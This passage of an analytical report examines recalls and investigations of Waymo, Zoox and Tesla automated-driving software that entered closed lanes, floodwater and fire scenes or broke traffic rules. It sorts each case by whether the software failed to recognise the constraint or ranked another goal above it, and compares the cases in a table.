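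Hazard avoidance also explains only part of the defect. It could explain why a car drove between the cones, but Waymo's description includes driving at speed inside the zone. A car that had identified the zone should have slowed down once it was past the hazard. At least some of the cars may therefore not have detected that they were in a work zone, or may have had no rule for what to do once in a closed lane.

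The remedy addresses both explanations. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more suitable priority over other freeway hazards, and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is useful because the software can do it before it is certain that the car is in a construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts stopping distance from 105 metres to about 50.

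Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a robotaxi that carried a San Francisco couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed in May while police chased it. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the new software by 29 June.

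Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company was still working on a remedy then, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

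The new recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June remedy covered only the fifth, so the autumn entries don't prove that the June software failed on the cars that received it. They do show that the fleet still had the problem. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he attributes to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, although his link leads to Waymo's filing. The wording suggests that the system at least partly failed to recognise the constraint.

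The day after the three entries in November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Of all the freeway incidents, this one looks most like a planner putting progress first, since overtaking slow vehicles is a normal way to make progress. But if the software didn't recognise the roadblock and registered only slow vehicles with open road ahead, a planner with good priorities might also have tried to pass.

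Of the 24 entries that Waymo has reported, 15 happened on three days. All the cars run similar software, so if one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. The 24 entries are therefore weaker evidence than 24 independent failures would be. Because the entries cluster, Waymo also has a chance to prevent later ones. For example, if cars reach a closure ten minutes apart and staff can remove that stretch of road from the fleet's map within five minutes of the first mistake, only one car enters.

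### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed for 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. Waymo says the defect occurs on "higher speed roadways", but it left the report's cause field blank.

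The software detected the water, so its perception did not fail completely. At least three explanations remain, and each fits a different label.

The planner may have compared the risk of driving on with the risk of stopping. For example, it might have estimated a 30 per cent chance that the water was impassable, with a penalty of 100 for driving into impassable water and 40 for stopping on a fast road, where another car might hit it from behind. Driving on would then have had an expected penalty of 30, less than the penalty for stopping, so the car would have continued. On a slower street, where stopping carried a penalty of only 10, it would have stopped. This would explain why the defect affects faster roads. It would also mean that the planner treated the constraint as a penalty that other penalties could outweigh, not as a fixed limit.

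A written rule against stopping in a fast lane could have produced the same behaviour if it took priority over the rule about water. Alternatively, the software may have needed more certainty to stop than to slow down. Depth is hard to judge because cameras and lidar mainly register the water's surface. If the estimate never reached the level that triggers a stop, the software did not recognise that the constraint applied, even though the car had detected the flood.

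Waymo's description doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the case is undetermined. The competing goal is also unknown. It could have been maintaining speed, avoiding a rear-end collision or not blocking the road.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy without changing the planner. It restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. Such limits work regardless of the planner's priorities, because a car can't enter a flood on a road the fleet isn't using, but they depend on someone predicting the flood. Waymo described the restrictions as "additional", which implies that it already had some and that the car reached the water despite them.

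In a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required the company to describe it in an amended report. The fault could persist if Waymo's engineers change only how the car detects water and either of the first two explanations is correct, or if they change only the penalties or the ranking and the third is correct.

### An officer's signal and a burning building

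The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

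The software probably treated the order to stop as over once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, it had recognised the constraint seconds earlier but no longer did when the car set off. This resembles the Zoox recall of May 2025, in which the software could lose track of a person lying beside the car.

A two-second delay, as suggested earlier for a folded stop arm, would be too short here because a passing lorry can hide an officer for longer. The car should treat the officer's order to stop as still in force until it detects a new signal from the officer or has good evidence that the officer has left. It may then wait for a signal that never comes, so it also needs a way to ask for help.

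Zoox reported a simpler recognition failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 robotaxis. On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. An empty robotaxi drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no other similar event and updated the software to better detect and respond to heavy smoke.

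### Crossing lane lines to clear an intersection

Zoox's December 2025 recall involves a goal much closer to the one in the school bus case. Between 26 August and 5 December, the company found 62 instances of its vehicles unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection, a little over four a week. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles, including test cars with drivers on board.

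Zoox lists three causes among those it found:

- **Mislabelled double-parked vehicles.** The software may have taken a car waiting in a queue for a parked one and tried to go round it. This would be a false alarm that triggers a legitimate exception, like the false obstacle reports that could have undermined Bogdoll and colleagues' policy.
- **Unexpected routing changes.** A car that is told late to turn may cut across a line to make the turn.
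- **Poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.** A car caught in an intersection when the queue ahead stops may edge to one side to let others through.

Only the third cause clearly involves a courtesy rule. If the planner deliberately crossed the line to make room, that rule outranked lane-keeping. But "poorly executed" could also mean the planner intended to stay in its lane and failed. In that case, the ranking was sound and the fault was in how the planner built or followed its path.

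Some of the vehicles stopped in front of the oncoming lane after crossing the line, as a robotaxi did after a wide right turn on 26 August. A maneuver meant to avoid blocking one stream of traffic could therefore block another, at greater risk. Zoox reported no collisions from these stops.

Zoox's report doesn't divide the 62 instances among the causes, so one label for the whole recall would be misleading. An update on 7 November addressed some of the causes, and another on 19 December addressed more. The need for two updates fits the company's account of several separate faults.

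### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall is the only case here in which the company clearly designed the car to break the rule. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles with the beta version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In its January 2022 defect report to NHTSA, Tesla described a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

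The function worked only if the driver had turned it on, every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was sufficient, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car made a full stop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

The conditions were a serious attempt to make the exception safe. At 5.6 mph a car can stop within a metre of starting to brake, and many drivers also roll through empty intersections. But most of the conditions depended on perception. If the software missed a cyclist, it would treat the intersection as clear and the car would roll through. A full stop gives the car and its driver more time to notice someone they missed. The exception removed that time when the system was most likely to have wrongly judged it unnecessary.

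The label "outranked" fits most closely, because a written exception for convenience took precedence over the duty to stop. Tesla fixed the problem by disabling the function. If a network had learned the same behavior by imitation, removing it would be harder because there would be no function to switch off. Developers would have to change the training or add a check on the network's output.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

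In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving to decide whether a suspected defect needs deeper investigation. The evaluation began with 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars ran red lights, and others entered the wrong lane or made turns that signs or markings prohibited. By December 2025, NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations.

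Some drivers reported that the car didn't stay stopped for the whole red light, and others reported that it didn't stop fully or displayed the wrong signal. A wrong signal on the display suggests that the system didn't recognise the constraint, although the display may not show exactly what the planner uses. If the car displays the red light correctly but still sets off, it could be following the car beside it, reacting to the signal for another lane, or giving the light too little weight.

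Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla then made changes. This is weak evidence of a problem recognising that layout, since a general preference for progress should cause violations in many places. Such a problem wouldn't explain the incidents elsewhere, so this report classifies the investigation as a whole as undetermined.

The human driver also makes violations harder to diagnose, because a violation is completed only if the software makes a mistake and the driver does not correct it in time. NHTSA therefore set out to examine both how the software behaved and whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

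An October 2026 petition about school zones is weaker evidence because it is an allegation. Anyone can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation, and the agency then decides whether to grant the request. The table below omits the petition.

### Whether more assertive driving led to violations

In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", as one of its product directors put it. He said the service needed the change to grow in San Francisco's busy traffic. The article also described cars starting quickly when lights turned green and making illegal U-turns. Police in San Bruno, California, had stopped a Waymo car for such a turn that September.

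Greater assertiveness could lead to violations. In the earlier example of the double-parked van, the planner weighed a penalty for waiting against one for crossing the solid line, and crossed when the predicted wait exceeded 50 seconds. If developers raise the waiting penalty by a fifth to make the car more assertive, the threshold falls to 42 seconds, and the car crosses more often even though the crossing penalty hasn't changed.

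If the software ranked its goals in strict order, with obeying the solid line above avoiding a wait, the same change would have no effect. The link therefore depends on how Waymo's software combines its goals, which the company has not disclosed in enough detail to establish the link. Developers can also make a car more assertive without changing any penalty, for example by improving its forecasts of when other drivers will yield.

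The public evidence for a link is mostly timing. The reports appeared in the same months as the school bus violations, and both involve cars that are less likely to hold others up. But Waymo traced the recalled fault to a forecasting change, and its anti-blocking features were older. Waymo also didn't mention assertiveness in its reports on work zones and floodwater, but that omission isn't strong evidence against a link because a company has little reason to volunteer one.

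The U-turn alone doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the "no U-turn" sign or gave it too little weight, because either error would have led to the same turn.

A developer could test whether violations are linked to the progress objective by replaying the same encounters with several different progress weights. If the planner treats a constraint as a penalty to be weighed against progress, violations should rise as the weight rises, perhaps suddenly at a threshold. If another rule takes priority over the constraint, violations should depend on whether that rule applies. If the software doesn't recognise the constraint, lowering the weight may slow the car without preventing violations.

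### The cases compared

In the table, "undetermined" means that the public account fits more than one label.

| Case | Constraint | Competing goal | Stated cause | Label | Remedy | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Stay stopped while signals are on | Not impeding priority vehicles | Wrong priority, after a change in forecasting | Outranked | New priority | Whether the priority was written or learned |
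| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Keep out of closed ramps | None stated | Signs not recognised | Unrecognised | Operational changes, then new software | Why the cars missed the signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | Avoiding other hazards | Wrong priority, poor recognition or both | Undetermined | Better recognition, new priority, lower speed | Which hazards, and which cause applied to each car |
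| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | None stated | Poor recognition and failure to avoid closures | Probably unrecognised | No freeway driving; final remedy in development in November | Why entries continued after June |
| Waymo, floodwater, April 2026 | Don't enter impassable water | None stated | None | Undetermined | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development in May | Why the car slowed but didn't stop |
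| Waymo, police signals, 2026 | Obey the officer | None stated | Officer temporarily hidden | Probably unrecognised | New software | What made the car set off |
| Zoox, lane lines, 2025 | Stay in lane | Not blocking cross traffic, in some cases | Several, including mislabelled vehicles and late route changes | Mixed | Two software updates | How many instances each cause explains |
| Zoox, smoke, June 2026 | Keep out of a fire scene | None stated | Heavy smoke not detected | Unrecognised | New software | Why the software missed the smoke |
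| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | Make a full stop | Convenience | Designed in | Outranked | Function disabled | How often cars used it |
| Tesla, red lights and lanes, 2025 | Obey signals and lane rules | None stated | Under investigation when opened | Undetermined | Changes at one Maryland intersection | The cause of each violation |

No case in the table is labelled "priced", although much of the research on reward design concerns that failure. An outsider can see a missed sign on video, and a company can describe a wrong priority in a sentence, but identifying a priced constraint requires examining the weights or testing how the car's behaviour changes with them. Recall reports don't include such tests, so some of the undetermined cases could be priced, and the table doesn't show that priced constraints are rare on the road.

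The companies also wrote most of these explanations themselves. In the reports on work zones, floodwater and smoke, the cause field is empty, and any explanation appears elsewhere in the form. A company may find it easier to admit that its software missed a sign than that the software recognised the sign and drove on. This would make unrecognised constraints look more common than they are. The Uber and Cruise crashes described earlier are better documented partly because outside investigators examined them.

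NHTSA's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report certain crashes, but not traffic violations that don't lead to a crash. Those violations become public through police officers, cameras, passengers or the company itself. Austin's school buses have cameras and freeway work zones have crews, so violations there are likely to be noticed, but a robotaxi that rolls through a stop sign on an empty street at night probably leaves no public record.

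Violation counts miss more errors in supervised systems because drivers correct some of them in time. If Tesla drivers corrected 95 in 100 attempts to run a red light, 80 completed violations would imply about 1,600 attempts. The number could be higher still, because drivers don't report every violation. Most Waymo and Zoox cars have no driver to correct them, but the companies own the cars and can search the recordings for similar events, as Zoox did before it reported 62 lane crossings. A company that searches carefully can therefore appear to have a worse record than one that waits for complaints.

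The table lists only failures, all in the United States. Waymo appears most often, but it also operates thousands of driverless cars, and none of the reports gives the number of closed lanes, flooded roads or police officers its cars responded to correctly.
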